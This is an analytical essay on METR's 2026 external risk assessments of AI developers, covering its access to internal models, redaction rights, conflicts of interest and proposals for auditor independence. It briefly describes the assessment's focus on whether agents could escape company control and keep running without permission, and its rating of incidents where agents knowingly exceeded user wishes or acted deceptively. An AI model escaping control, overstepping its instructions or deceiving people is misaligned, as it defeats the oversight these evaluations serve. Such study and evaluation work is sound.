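METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR carried out its own assessment instead of starting from a company's argument that its models were safe. It mainly asked whether agents could escape the company's control and keep running without permission.

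METR organised its findings around which harmful actions agents could take (means), why they might try (motive), and whether the company's controls would let them succeed (opportunity). Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's statement that the companies let it test internal models, including their written reasoning, and review non-public evidence.

METR (2026) gathered evidence by setting agents open-ended tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also rated known incidents separately for how far an agent had knowingly exceeded what the user wanted and how deceptive the agent had been. It drew, too, on public results, such as a test in which agents recreated complex programs that would take people weeks, and on what nobody had reported seeing.

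This approach makes it harder for a developer to frame the question. METR had to spend much of its effort in the May review of Anthropic's report on the faults of one staff survey. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, it could choose what to measure and look at several companies in the same period. A fault common to all of them might also be easier to spot this way than in reviews of single models.

The companies still had considerable control. METR wrote a private report for each of them, and they could approve which non-public evidence it used in the public one. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers are much better placed than they were in November, although they still have to take METR's word for this. A developer that expected to do badly could presumably have declined to take part.

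### Access and the right to publish

METR's access and its freedom to publish have varied separately. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

| Assessment | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one employee interview | Review it for confidential material; Anthropic changed nothing |
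| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Internal models at four developers and some non-public evidence | Decide which non-public evidence METR could publish |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, model access for ten working days | Edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part; Anthropic did neither |
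| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

The November assessment had the best access to internal records but left the public with the largest known gaps. An evaluator who sees more confidential material will usually have more to leave out. The number of redactions alone is therefore not a reliable measure of how open a company is, since a company could get a report with no redactions by showing the evaluator nothing confidential.

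Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analyses, but it reserves the right to require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

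In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four assessors makes OpenAI less dependent on the methods and opinions of one. But if each examines a different subject, none will be able to check another's conclusions. A delay can also matter a great deal when a company releases new models every few months.

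Brundage and colleagues propose a scale, called AI Assurance Levels, that would help readers compare such arrangements. It ranges from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, so a favourable result at a low level would count for less than the same result at a high one.

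By this reasoning, the October misalignment review belongs near the bottom of the scale, since METR read a single company-written document. Placing an evaluator's staff inside a company should allow much more confidence, because they can follow up an odd result without waiting for the next report. For the highest level, evaluators also need to choose which records they examine and compare them with records the company does not control. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the acceleration assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an evaluator whose access was designed to resist deception could have insisted on the check.

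### Who chooses the evaluator?

Anthropic likens METR's embedded staff to resident bank examiners. Unlike METR's staff, a bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

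SE Gyges relies partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI laboratories. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. In the acceleration assessment, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, which reduces the problem, but the case shows how small the pool of qualified people is.

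Money is less of a concern than in most audits, but it is still a concern. Anthropic did not pay METR for the acceleration assessment, but it did supply free tokens (free use of its models), which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR also discloses that AI companies have provided access and tokens that it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR's reliance on developers for access is probably a bigger concern. An evaluator that offends every developer could keep its donors but lose the records it needs, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

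METR's publications are some evidence against the strongest version of this objection. METR has called one Anthropic report inadequate for its purpose and another far from adequate, suggested that a public estimate was misleading, and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. A captured evaluator would probably have been gentler. This evidence is limited because the public sees only the criticisms that METR chose to publish and the companies allowed.

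The experiment with factories in Gujarat suggests how to reduce the pressure. It combined random assignment of auditors, payment from a common fund and spot checks. An AI version could draw evaluators from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers, and let a public body decide who gets access. Random assignment would be difficult while only a few organisations can do the work, but the fund and the spot checks would not require a large pool of evaluators.

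The new American arrangement does not go that far. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

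If the companies select and pay these auditors, they will have the same influence over them that New York employers had over the auditors of their hiring tools. The timetable is also odd, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first auditors may have to wait for the standards or agree on temporary ones with their clients. Hiring them first could still save time if the companies don't use the gap to negotiate lenient standards.

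### Relying on a judgement that nobody else can check

The case for confidential access is that METR learned things that public disclosure would not have revealed. METR got Anthropic to correct its answer about training pressure, found that the company's private estimate of acceleration was less definite than its public one, and changed its view of the company's monitoring after reading withheld examples. All three made the company's position look worse. But in the pilot review, confidential evidence helped Anthropic, because redacted information persuaded METR that the reassuring conclusions about Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1.

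The argument against trusting METR's judgement is that readers can't tell whether it is sound. METR has no long record of predictions for them to check, and the catastrophes in question are too rare to provide one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but most readers couldn't tell if both organisations had overlooked the same problem.

Even an evaluator with conflicts of interest can be useful if confidential access gives it much better evidence and it publishes a reasonable share of what it finds. Suppose an evaluator with access would find 90 per cent of the serious problems at a company, while critics who see only public material would find 40 per cent. The evaluator would have to leave more than 55 per cent of its discoveries unreported before the public learned less from it than from the critics. These numbers are invented, and a sceptic might choose worse ones. Critics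 can also still use the public material.

The two approaches could be combined better than they are now. A second evaluator could study the same redacted evidence and record its conclusion before seeing METR's. If one estimated that progress had doubled and the other that it had barely changed, readers would learn something important without seeing any secrets. Anthropic could also agree to release redacted evidence after two or three years, when most of it would be of little use to competitors. It could give an outsider a hash of the evidence now, so that any later changes could be detected.

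Forecasts would help sooner. In the pilot review, METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, partly to expose surprises. Evaluators could do the same, for instance by publishing their estimate of the chance that a developer will find a serious incident in its old transcripts within six months. After a few dozen such forecasts, readers could compare them with what happened and get some idea of how far to trust an evaluator's confidence.
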